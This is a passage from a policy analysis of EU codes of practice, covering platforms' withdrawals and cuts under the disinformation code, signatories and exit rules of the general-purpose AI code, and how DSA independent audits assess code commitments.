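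What a code can include also depends on whether it comes before or after the law. The disinformation code was written when there was hardly any law on the subject, so it could go beyond legal requirements, and platforms promised to support media literacy and fact-checking. The GPAI code is supposed to stay within the AI Act, so experts could not properly add a precaution that no article of the Act covers, even if they discovered that developers should take it.

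In practice the limit is looser than it sounds. A duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks could mean a week of testing or a year, and whoever writes the code largely decides which. Much of the substantive rule-making therefore still took place outside Parliament, as it did with the disinformation code. The GPAI code adds nothing to the law, but it probably does affect developers' daily work.

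Vander Maelen and Griffin's argument that codes are nearly obligatory in practice, which they developed for the DSA, is therefore relevant here. As written, the AI Act fits the argument better than the DSA does. The DSA mentions companies that refuse to join only in a recital, whereas the AI Act's articles put the burden on all non-signatories.

The extra burden of not signing is limited, however, because any regulated company has to be able to show that it obeys the law, and the Act lets the alternative differ from the code as long as it is adequate for meeting the duty. A developer with its own well-documented safety process might satisfy the Commission without much extra work. A small company with no such process has far more reason to sign, since it can follow the code instead of inventing one.

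The AI Act's approach provides less accountability. The signatories of the disinformation code wrote its promises and chose to accept them, so they are to blame for any that are weak. With the GPAI code, experts wrote the text, companies decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate. No single body controlled all three steps, and nobody held a formal vote. The experts also agreed not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Outsiders can compare the published drafts to see which measures grew weaker, but they may have to wait several years to learn who asked for the changes.

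The GPAI code may also be more temporary than the disinformation code, which has no planned successor. Providers can rely on the GPAI code only until a harmonised standard covers their duties. European standards bodies draft by consensus, and industry plays a large part in their work. If they write a standard for general-purpose models, AI companies could gain more control over its text than they had over the code's. Following the standard would also give them a presumption of conformity, which the code does not offer.

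## Leaving a code, or signing only part of it

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise in an EU code can usually get out of the promise without breaking it. It can leave the code, delete the promise from its subscription document, make the promise depend on what competitors do, reserve the right to change it later, or close the part of its business that the promise covers. Signatories of the disinformation code did all of these between 2023 and 2025.

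| Form of exit | Example | What became of the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Twitter, May 2023 | All of them ended |
| Partial withdrawal | Google and LinkedIn, January 2025 | Those on fact-checking ended, while many others continued |
| Conditional signature | TikTok, January 2025 | Those on fact-checking apply only if similar services make them too |
| Staying in while changing policy | Meta, January 2025 | Most of those on fact-checking continue, but Meta may revise them |
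| Ending the activity | Meta's ban on political ads, October 2025 | Those on political ads lost most of their purpose |

### Twitter's departure

Twitter signed the first disinformation code in 2018 and agreed to the 2022 version a few months before Elon Musk bought the company. It filed its only report under the new version in early 2023. According to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*, Twitter was the only major platform to send an incomplete report, which was short of data and had no commitment to empower fact-checkers. By then Musk had cut thousands of jobs, and the company's entire Brussels office was gone.

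Late on Friday 26 May 2023, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, announced on Twitter that the company was leaving the disinformation code, and added, "You can run but you can't hide." He warned that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation on 25 August, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms, and that the Commission's teams would be ready to enforce it. Twitter had still not confirmed its withdrawal the next day, according to DW's *EU* (2023).

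Breton and Věra Jourová, who promised Twitter urgent scrutiny, could threaten to enforce the law but could not keep the company in the code. The code's preamble allows signatories to withdraw, and they face no penalty for doing so.

Twitter had almost stopped taking part by February, so its withdrawal changed little inside the company. It affected outsiders more, because X, as Twitter is now called, no longer publishes national figures under the code every six months, and TrustLab's second study did not cover it.

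Twitter's departure seems better explained by its new owner, who disliked content moderation and had dismissed many of the people who did it, than by the approach of the DSA's August deadline. The law applied to Twitter whether or not it stayed in the code, and every other large platform faced the same deadline without leaving.

X did stay in the EU code against hate speech, and it signed the revised version that became part of the DSA framework in January 2025. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls it paradoxical that large platforms embraced the hate speech code in the same week that they retreated from fact-checking.

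The difference makes sense given what each code adds to the law. Hate speech is illegal in the EU, and the DSA already requires platforms to deal with complaints about illegal posts, so the hate speech code mainly adds deadlines and outside tests to work that X has to do anyway. The disinformation code asks platforms to cooperate with professional fact-checkers and help pay for their work, much of which concerns lawful posts. X relies instead on Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to each other's posts.

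### The cuts of January 2025

On 22 January 2025 the Commission published new subscription documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation that is itself a signatory, compared them with the 2022 documents. It counted the measures the companies had accepted for each of 11 services and added the counts together, so a measure accepted for both Facebook and Instagram counted twice. It also counted four commitments that have no separate measures as one measure each, so a service could have at most 132 accepted measures.

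Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* puts the total at 855 in 2022 and 586 in 2025, a fall of 31%.

| Chapter of the code | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising placements | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
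| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency Centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
| Task-force | 66 | 63 | −5% |

The figure of 855 is probably ten too high. The analysis counts 23 measures on monitoring for Google Advertising, but the chapter contains only 13. Democracy Reporting International lowered that service's total by ten in its later report and made some smaller changes. Added together, the totals for the 11 services in that report fall from 845 to 581, still a drop of 31%.

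A bigger problem is that the count weights every measure equally, so joining a committee counts as much as labelling false videos. The chapters on monitoring, the Transparency Centre and the Task-force deal with running the code, and platforms mostly kept those promises. Excluding these three chapters, the total fell from 490 to 273, or by 44%. The headline figure therefore understates how far platforms withdrew from countering disinformation.

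Some of the deletions matter less than others. Every platform dropped Commitment 27, a promise to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted access to their data. That promise had become partly redundant because Article 40 of the DSA makes national regulators responsible for vetting researchers. Google Advertising and TikTok, which said they did not allow political ads, account for 48 of the 58 measures dropped on political advertising.

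Even so, the cuts were large. A service that left the code altogether would give up at most 132 measures. In January 2025 the platforms together gave up about twice that number, though none of them left.

Companies differed widely in how much of the code they dropped. Microsoft roughly halved its promises for each of its three services. Bing withdrew from nearly all the measures on the integrity of services, including one on working with other platforms to understand malicious deepfakes. Microsoft Advertising withdrew its promises to devote enough money and staff to the code and to report on its progress every year. TikTok cut 37% of its measures, Google cut between 21% and 39%, depending on the service, and Facebook and Instagram cut about 15%.

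### The reasons Google and LinkedIn gave

In the explanation the code requires, Google wrote that fact-checking was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for YouTube and Search to reduce the risk of disinformation. This wording repeats the code's own test without giving a reason why the measures fail it. Google added that its users had other ways to judge whether information was accurate, but Democracy Reporting International found that Google named none of them in the document.

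*Fact-checking and content moderation* (Car, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that Google would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, or use them to rank content. It was instead allowing some YouTube users to add notes to videos. Yet Google Search was already showing summaries of fact-checks to users in the EU. The summaries were clearly practicable, though Google could reasonably have argued that they did little good.

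LinkedIn argued that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risk of disinformation. Democracy Reporting International found that this conflicted with LinkedIn's own risk assessment for 2024, which rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. The assessment also listed work with external fact-checkers as one way LinkedIn reduces that risk.

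LinkedIn explained its decision poorly, but it may have been right about its risk. Nine months after it dropped its promises, it had by far the lowest share of false posts of the six platforms that Science Feedback measured, which is some evidence that it didn't need the promises.

LinkedIn also dropped its promises on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and complaining that such terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replies that the code, with its specific indicators, is easier to audit than the DSA's broad duties. That may well be true, but very large platforms must be audited on their DSA duties anyway, whereas they can avoid an audit of a promise in the code by not making it.

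LinkedIn's remark is the most direct evidence that the coming audits caused some of the cuts. The evidence from services that did not face audits is mixed. WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International describes as outside the DSA's scope in principle, cut only about 9% of their measures. But Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission has not designated as a very large platform either, cut 57%, more than any other service, so the companies' general attitudes to the code evidently mattered too.

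The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) protested on the day the documents came out. EFCSN (2025) called it incongruous for platforms to abandon measures "as the Code gains legal strength" after accepting them when they were voluntary. But the Code's greater legal force also gave companies a legal reason to commit to less.

### TikTok's condition and Meta's caveat

The 26 fact-checking measures that survived belong to just three services: Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Their owners both qualified what they had signed.

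TikTok dropped its promises to build fact-checkers' work into its service and to help create a shared repository of fact-checks. It kept other promises, such as paying fact-checkers sustainably and giving them relevant information, but only "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise".

A conditional promise can help bring companies into a code and keep them there. Suppose two video platforms would each pay €5 million a year for fact-checking, but only if the other did the same. If both sign on that condition, both pay, and each has a reason to stay because its departure would release the other. TikTok's condition might have worked this way if Google had kept its promises.

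In documents published the same day, Google instead withdrew YouTube from all the fact-checking measures. If YouTube provides a "similar service", as its short videos suggest, the condition on TikTok's promise had already failed and TikTok had no obligation to fact-checkers. If only Instagram and Facebook count, TikTok has to keep its promise for as long as Meta does. An auditor would have to decide which services count before checking what TikTok had done.

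Meta surprised observers by keeping most of its commitments. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and attacked European rules as censorship. Two weeks later, Facebook's new subscription document still included nine of its 11 fact-checking measures.

However, Meta commented that the chapter "covers the current practices for Facebook and Instagram in the EU", and that the company would keep under review whether to change its commitments if those practices changed, for example if it introduced Community Notes. This would let Meta fit its commitments to its practices, although commitments are supposed to limit what a company may do later. If Meta ended fact-checking in Europe, it could change the document to match and would arguably have broken no commitment.

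An EU official acknowledged that if Meta wanted to withdraw from its commitments, "we cannot force them to stay", according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*, an AFP report. The official added that merely signing the code did not earn a platform a "presumption of innocence".

Meta has nevertheless kept paying fact-checkers in the EU, which Botan attributes to the DSA. Meta's caveat may be only a lawyer's precaution, but it leaves the fact-checking chapter vulnerable, and that chapter was the clearest difference between the 2022 code and its predecessor. EFCSN worried that Meta's "precarious agreement" would lower the standard for other platforms. That could happen through TikTok's condition, which lets it drop its own commitments immediately if Meta withdraws its promises for Facebook and Instagram. No large platform would then have any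 fact-checking commitments left.

### Banning political ads instead of disclosing them

Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, saying that they did not allow political ads. Google banned them in response to the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which took effect in October 2025. It argued that the regulation defined political advertising too broadly for the company to identify such ads reliably on a large scale.

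Meta later did the same. Facebook's document from January 2025 still contained 21 of its 24 measures on political advertising, but Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU on 6 October. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* notes that Meta withdrew the service instead of adapting its systems to comply with the regulation. Meta did not have to delete any commitments to do this, though a commitment to label political ads has little effect when the platform officially carries none.

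Democracy Reporting International objects that a platform banning political ads still has to decide which ads are political, so the code's measures on a common definition remain relevant, and that it could still report how many ads it removed and how quickly. TikTok said it would "endeavour" to keep publishing such figures. During elections in Romania, Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting round TikTok's ban.

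Two studies from 2026 suggest that Meta's ban also leaks:

- **Hungary.** Political Capital, a Hungarian research organisation, searched Meta's public library of ads for the 106 constituency candidates of Fidesz, then the ruling party. Fourteen had run political ads in January, three months before the parliamentary election. They ran at least 162 between them, and the four most active candidates were responsible for 122. The platform caught only a fraction of these ads, according to Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site.
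- **Romania.** On Facebook pages in Romania, the civic group Funky Citizens counted 437 ads whose content was political. Meta's label for political ads appeared on just 21, or about 5%, as EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports.

Neither study shows how many ads Meta stopped. Most of the Fidesz candidates had no ads that the researchers could find, and Facebook carried hundreds of thousands of political ads in the EU in 2019, so the total has very probably fallen substantially.

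Voters may see fewer political ads under a ban, but the ads that get through may be harder to scrutinise. Under the old system, an ad that a candidate declared as political appeared in a public archive, often with the amount spent. Under a ban, a candidate who declares an ad as political cannot run it, and so has a strong incentive to present it as something else.

### Who has joined the disinformation code

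Membership of the disinformation code grew from 34 in June 2022 to 42 in February 2025, while the number of measures that large platforms accepted fell by nearly a third. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to the code's strength.

One reason is that many of the newcomers are not platforms. QuotaClimat, a French association that monitors how the media cover climate change, joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. According to Torrente (2026), in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, it was the first organisation specialising in climate information to join. Torrente, writing for the association, says the code is the only way for many civil society groups to deal directly with the large platforms. QuotaClimat will attend two plenary meetings a year and join working groups on monitoring, elections and the rapid response system.

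Groups like QuotaClimat are useful as additional informed critics of the platforms, but they cannot replace a promise that YouTube has dropped. Torrente describes the large platforms as still belonging to the code in October 2026, and none is known to have left since Twitter did.

### Who signed the general-purpose AI code

The GPAI code had 26 full signatories when the European Commission published its list at the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite its concern that the AI Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*).

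Meta refused to sign the general-purpose AI code, arguing that it would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The company was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

xAI, Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it supported the part that promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

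*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This is hard to believe literally, since Meta refused and xAI signed only part of the code, but the prospect of closer scrutiny and larger fines for those outside the code did put pressure on companies.

A company that accepts one code may reject the other. Meta remains in the disinformation code but refused to sign the GPAI code. Musk withdrew Twitter from the disinformation code, but his AI company, xAI, signed the GPAI code's safety chapter, which is its most demanding. What a company signs evidently depends more on what a particular commitment would require of it than on its general view of EU regulation. An AI developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities may find the safety chapter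 easier to accept than copyright rules that affect its training data.

By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories. Eight of the original 26 names were gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta, LINAGORA and Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, had joined. The eight made up 31% of the original list, the same proportion as the measures that platforms deleted from the disinformation code, but their absence matters much less because none of them is a leading developer of AI models.

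The Commission does not explain on its list why their names disappeared. Some may never have provided a general-purpose model, in which case their signatures had no legal use. They may not have withdrawn at all, since the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named.

### The rules for leaving

A signatory of the GPAI code may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. It may also opt out of a whole chapter, but it can then no longer use the code to show that it meets the duties covered by that chapter.

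The Commission suggests that companies outside the code do a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in the code. A developer that left because it found the safety chapter too burdensome might therefore have to go through that chapter line by line to explain what it was doing instead. The AI Office might also ask more often for access to the developer's models to evaluate them.

Unlike platforms under the disinformation code, AI developers cannot opt out of a single measure. A developer might accept all of the safety chapter except one expensive test. Under the disinformation code's rules, it would drop the test, explain why and keep the rest. Under the GPAI code, it can perform the test properly, give up the whole chapter or quietly do the test badly. The rule may therefore encourage companies to neglect measures that they cannot formally drop.

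A company could also leave the code without announcing a withdrawal, by declining to sign an updated version. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, with the first review due by the summer of 2027. If it changes the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version.

Platforms that signed the disinformation code could have dropped commitments at any time after 2022, but they made most of their cuts when the request for recognition gave them an occasion to file new documents. A revised GPAI code would give every AI developer a similar occasion. The extra time that the AI Act gives older models runs out at about the same time, in August 2027.

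### Whether AI companies will leave when costs rise

The disinformation code suggests a pessimistic prediction for the GPAI code. Platforms made many promises while these demanded little of them, then withdrew almost a third shortly before auditors could check them. AI companies also signed when signing demanded little, with a lenient first year ahead of them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the two codes are alike, we can expect AI companies to leave the GPAI code or cut back their commitments soon.

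They had not done so by December 2026, as far as is publicly known. The best-known developers were all still on the list in September, after the Commission's powers had begun. Most signatories had joined the taskforce in which they discuss the code with the AI Office (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code only days before enforcement started (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

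The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying in another way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents.

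Four months is a short test, and answering questions is a much smaller burden than paying a fine or withdrawing a model. But there are also reasons to think that AI companies have less to gain from leaving than platforms did. The most important is that leaving would let them drop less of the work. The following invented figures illustrate how the two decisions differ.

| Yearly cost | Video platform and the fact-checking chapter | AI developer and the safety chapter |
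|---|---|---|
| **If it signs** | | |
| The work itself | €5 million | €10 million |
| Audits or reports under the code | €1 million | €2 million |
| Total | €6 million | €12 million |
| **If it does not sign** | | |
| Work the law still requires | €2 million, for user-written notes | €10 million, for much the same tests |
| Explaining itself to the regulator | €1 million | €3 million |
| Total | €3 million | €13 million |

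The platform halves its costs by declining the chapter, because the DSA lets it replace fact-checkers with a cheaper measure that reduces the risk well enough. Declining is slightly more expensive than signing for the AI developer, because the AI Act itself requires it to test its models and reduce their risks.

This result depends on two untested assumptions. The first is that the Commission would demand tests as thorough as the code's from a non-signatory. If €6 million of testing were enough to satisfy the Act, a developer would spend €9 million in total outside the code and save €3 million by leaving. The second is that the AI Office will ask more of companies outside the code than of signatories. Its treatment of Meta, which has not signed, will test this, and signatories will notice if it asks less of Meta than of them.

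The retreat from the disinformation code is also weaker evidence about costs than it seems, because Twitter's change of owner, the bans on political ads and the change of government in Washington probably all contributed to it. Similar events could affect an AI company's commitment to its code, whatever compliance costs. A new owner might dislike the code, or the US government might press American developers to leave together. One departure could also make the next easier, because each developer watches its competitors, much as Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking would release TikTok from its own commitment.

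An AI company could also withhold a new model from the EU, much as Meta stopped running political ads there rather than follow the rules on them. This would not break any promise in the code. It would probably cost the company more than giving up political ads cost Meta, because models are the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while political ads were a small part of Meta's business. Delaying the release by a few months would cost less than never releasing the model in the EU, and it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary decision to launch first in the United States.

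Companies may be most likely to retreat by remaining signatories but doing less. Twitter submitted a nearly empty public report three months before it left the disinformation code. AI developers send their safety reports to the AI Office, so outsiders may not notice if the reports become less detailed. Several civil society groups and researchers raised a related concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

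## Independent audits of code commitments

After the disinformation code was recognised under the DSA, independent auditors with access to the companies' own records could examine its commitments for the first time. In 2019, national regulators asked the platforms for figures and mostly did not get them. A DSA auditor can demand such figures, see how the company produced them and question the staff responsible.

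Auditors have been checking compliance with the DSA's other duties since 2024. They have been good at catching small, well-defined failures but much weaker on the systemic-risk rules, which cover disinformation.

### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA and kept the commitments it accepted under recognised codes of conduct. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and may not try to influence the findings. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, cannot accept a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

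The Commission added detailed audit rules in a delegated regulation in October 2023. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), auditors must give one of three opinions on each obligation. "Positive" means the platform complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" means it failed to comply in some material respect.

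The accounting firm EY audited YouTube and four other Google services for the year to 31 May 2025. It generally gave a negative opinion if it found an error rate above 5%, or if a safeguard had worked properly for less than 95% of the year. One duty it checked was to publish terms and conditions in all the official languages of the countries a platform serves. EY found that 24 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were unavailable in at least two of these languages, so it gave a negative opinion and recommended that YouTube publish the missing versions by the end of February 2026.

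A platform has a month after receiving audit recommendations to adopt an implementation report on what it will do about them. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. Google had already fixed the worst of YouTube's 24 cases, but for the other 23 it promised only to assess the policies and act "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

No one has to audit the implementation report. In the 2024 audit report on Bing (Microsoft, 2024), the auditor expressly gave no assurance about Microsoft's reply. But the following year's auditor can check whether the company made the promised changes. EY did this at Google, where nine of the negative opinions in the second year concerned problems from the first year that Google fixed during the second audit.

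### Two rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count of the audit opinions, covering 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025. KPMG is not a neutral observer, because it sells these audits. KPMG, EY and Deloitte together carried out 17 of the first 19.

| Opinion on each obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
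| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors sometimes gave no opinion, yet the shares add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG evidently left those cases out. This could make the trend look better than it was. Suppose an auditor gives opinions on 100 obligations in the first year, split as in the 2024 column. The next year the platform changes nothing, but the auditor withholds an opinion on six of the 11 obligations it had rated negative. Of the 94 remaining opinions, 77% are positive and 5% are negative. The platform would appear to have improved about as much as the platforms in the table did.

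Some of the improvement was probably real. For each duty concerning recommendation systems, between 13% and 25% of opinions were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. Auditors hardly ever withheld an opinion on those duties, so withheld opinions can't explain the drop.

Readers learn much less from the overall opinion on each service, because under the delegated regulation a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. In 2025, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, about the same proportion as the year before. Google's five services together met 331 of 352 audited obligations, but all five received negative overall opinions. Google complains that this standard gives an inaccurate view of its compliance, and it has a point, since a service with one missing summary of its terms gets the same overall opinion as one that ignores risks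 to elections.

Google's preferred figure, that it met 94% of its obligations, is flawed because it gives every obligation the same weight. The counts of measures accepted under the disinformation code have the same flaw.

Comparisons between services are also risky. Wikipedia received no negative opinions in 2024 but had the highest share of them of any service in 2025. However, its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

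### Precise duties and vague ones

Auditors were much tougher on some duties than on others. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. These are KPMG's figures for 2025 on that duty and on the two main duties concerning systemic risks:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
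|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what happened to their reports, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Platforms were probably not that much better at protecting elections than at sending notifications. An auditor can check notifications by sampling reports and counting the replies that are late or missing, but no similar count can establish whether a platform's measures against systemic risks were "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

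In the first round, auditors mostly dealt with this difficulty by checking paperwork. Albert reviewed all 19 reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors asked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Before launching a new feature likely to have a critical impact, a platform must assess its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. None of them said that a particular feature had needed one, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

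Even on a narrower duty, auditors used very different methods. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares the first-round audits of eight social media services on Article 26(2), which requires services to let users declare that a post is commercial. This matters for influencers, who may be paid to promote a product or a politician. The auditors found all eight services compliant, but the only step they all took was to ask the company's managers how the system worked. Five of them examined how visible the label was to other users. Only Deloitte's report on LinkedIn gave a sample size, which was one video.

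Annabell found one apparent mistake. EY's report on Pinterest did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers, and seemed to cover only tools for advertisers. She also objects that auditors judged platforms using some definitions the platforms had supplied. Her earlier research had found several of these platforms' tools inadequate, so she may have been inclined to doubt the verdicts, but readers can confirm that the audit reports omit sample sizes.

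The audits led to some improvements. YouTube agreed to let people declare paid content when they upload videos from its mobile app. Facebook agreed to keep a central list of all the places where such content can appear. X, which relied on users to add hashtags such as #ad, rejected its auditor's advice to introduce a proper label, pointing out that the auditor had already found it compliant.

The results on researchers' access to data are harder to accept. In 2025, no service received a negative opinion on any part of Article 40, which sets the DSA's rules on this access. Yet only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback the random sample of posts it requested that year. The auditors may have had good reasons. The rules on access to non-public data had not fully taken effect, and auditors reached no conclusion on the duty to share public data for about a quarter of services. But someone who knew only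 that there were no negative opinions would think researchers were getting the data they needed.

### When the Commission is already investigating

An auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion when it gives no conclusion on an obligation. In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating at the time. In 2025 they again reached no conclusion on several social media platforms.

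The firms were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In a position paper, the group said auditors should often refrain from judging compliance with an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. It reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that another motive was the risk of legal or professional trouble for a firm if the Commission later contradicted its opinion.

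According to Albert, the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel has argued that these disclaimers have a doubtful legal basis. The text of the DSA gives the objection some support. Article 37(5) requires an auditor that was "unable" to audit something or express an opinion to explain why. This clearly covers an auditor who cannot get the documents, but it less clearly covers one who has them and worries that the Commission may have others. Auditors always work with incomplete evidence, and their opinions are understood to depend on what they examined.

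The Commission had not formally addressed the question when Albert wrote in late 2025. This matters because investigations often concern the most serious suspected failures and can last for years. If the Commission opens a case in 2024 and decides it in 2027, and the company's appeal ends in 2030, six yearly audits could omit an opinion on the disputed duty. A company under investigation would then receive fewer negative opinions than one the Commission had not investigated.

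Investigations can lead auditors to different conclusions. In 2025, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into them. KPMG reports that X's auditor gave X a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although the auditor had not given a negative opinion on any single obligation.

### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the group's advice. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks, but FTI gave opinions on those duties anyway. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions.

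FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said that it had covered the risks from its use of data in a separate document, but failed to produce it. X left borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people, and counted this policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI thought that X should also have considered whether leaving the posts up created risk, an important question for a platform that has left the disinformation code.

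X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission was investigating the same matters and might reach a different conclusion. For the second audit, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, and X, previously the only platform with negative opinions on systemic risk, received no negative opinion on any obligation.

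Albert thinks X replaced a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent. The sequence of events supports this view but doesn't prove X's motive. The DSA does not require platforms to keep the same auditor, and other EU laws require companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence. Whether FTI was right also remains unsettled. The Commission fined X in December 2025 over transparency, not systemic risk.

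One case is also weak evidence of how platforms usually behave. Of the 19 services in the first round, 17 kept their auditors for the second, although almost all of them had received at least one negative opinion. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025, remained its auditor, and gave it the same rating in 2026. Platforms evidently tolerate considerable criticism from their auditors. However, unlike X's, most of the negative opinions they accepted concerned problems that were cheap to fix.

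### Auditing the hate speech code

The commitments on hate speech were the first code commitments that auditors examined. The revised hate speech code became part of the DSA framework on 20 January 2025, so the second round of audits could cover only its first few months. For YouTube, EY examined the period from 20 January to 31 May.

The European Commission lists seven services among the code's signatories that are large enough to need audits. Five of them included the commitments in their 2025 reports, but auditors reached an opinion on only three, according to KPMG.

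| Service | Opinion on its hate speech commitments, 2025 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Positive with comments |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments |
| Facebook and Instagram | None, because of the Commission's investigations |
| X | None, although the report says that the audit covered hate speech |
| TikTok | The audit did not yet include the commitments |

YouTube's result is less serious than it sounds, because the code's central promise, on reviewing reports of illegal hate speech, largely overlaps with the DSA. For both YouTube and LinkedIn, the auditors tied their opinions on this promise to their opinions on the DSA duties. The audit of the code therefore added little about YouTube to what the audit of its legal duties had already shown.

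When the auditors gave an opinion on a commitment that overlapped less with the law, such as cooperating with other organisations or raising awareness, it was always positive. Those commitments are also the easiest to keep. A company that runs one awareness campaign can show the auditor that it ran, whether or not the campaign had any effect.

### The first audits of the disinformation commitments

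The audits began to cover the disinformation code a year later. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which draws on KPMG's analysis, predicted that every very large platform that had signed the code would have its commitments audited for the first time in the 2025–2026 round. The companies publish the results with their other DSA reports, usually in late November. On 1 December 2026, Scott and Jahangir noted that some of that year's documents had not yet appeared.

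These audits cover only the commitments a service still has. YouTube and Google Search no longer have any on fact-checking, so a positive audit opinion on Google would not cover fact-checking on either service. Facebook and Instagram kept most of their fact-checking commitments, so there is far more for an auditor to find fault with there. If Google kept the same audit year as before, its auditor also had only the 11 months from 1 July 2025 to examine.

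TikTok's commitments to fact-checkers depend on whether YouTube is a "similar service", so TikTok's auditor has to decide that first. An audit firm that avoids deciding when a new feature is "critical" may be reluctant to make this decision too.

The auditor of Facebook and Instagram withheld an opinion on hate speech because of the Commission's investigations, and it could do the same on disinformation while the Commission has related cases open. If it gave no opinion on Meta's many fact-checking commitments, the audit would lose much of its value.

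When auditors reach a conclusion, they can test claims that researchers have had to take on trust. Suppose a platform reports that it labelled 10,000 false videos in Slovakia. The auditor draws 200 of them at random from the company's records, opens each one as a Slovak user would see it, and finds 16 with no label. The error rate is 8%, above the 5% that EY usually allows, so the opinion is negative. If six labels were missing, the error rate would be 3% and the opinion could be positive.

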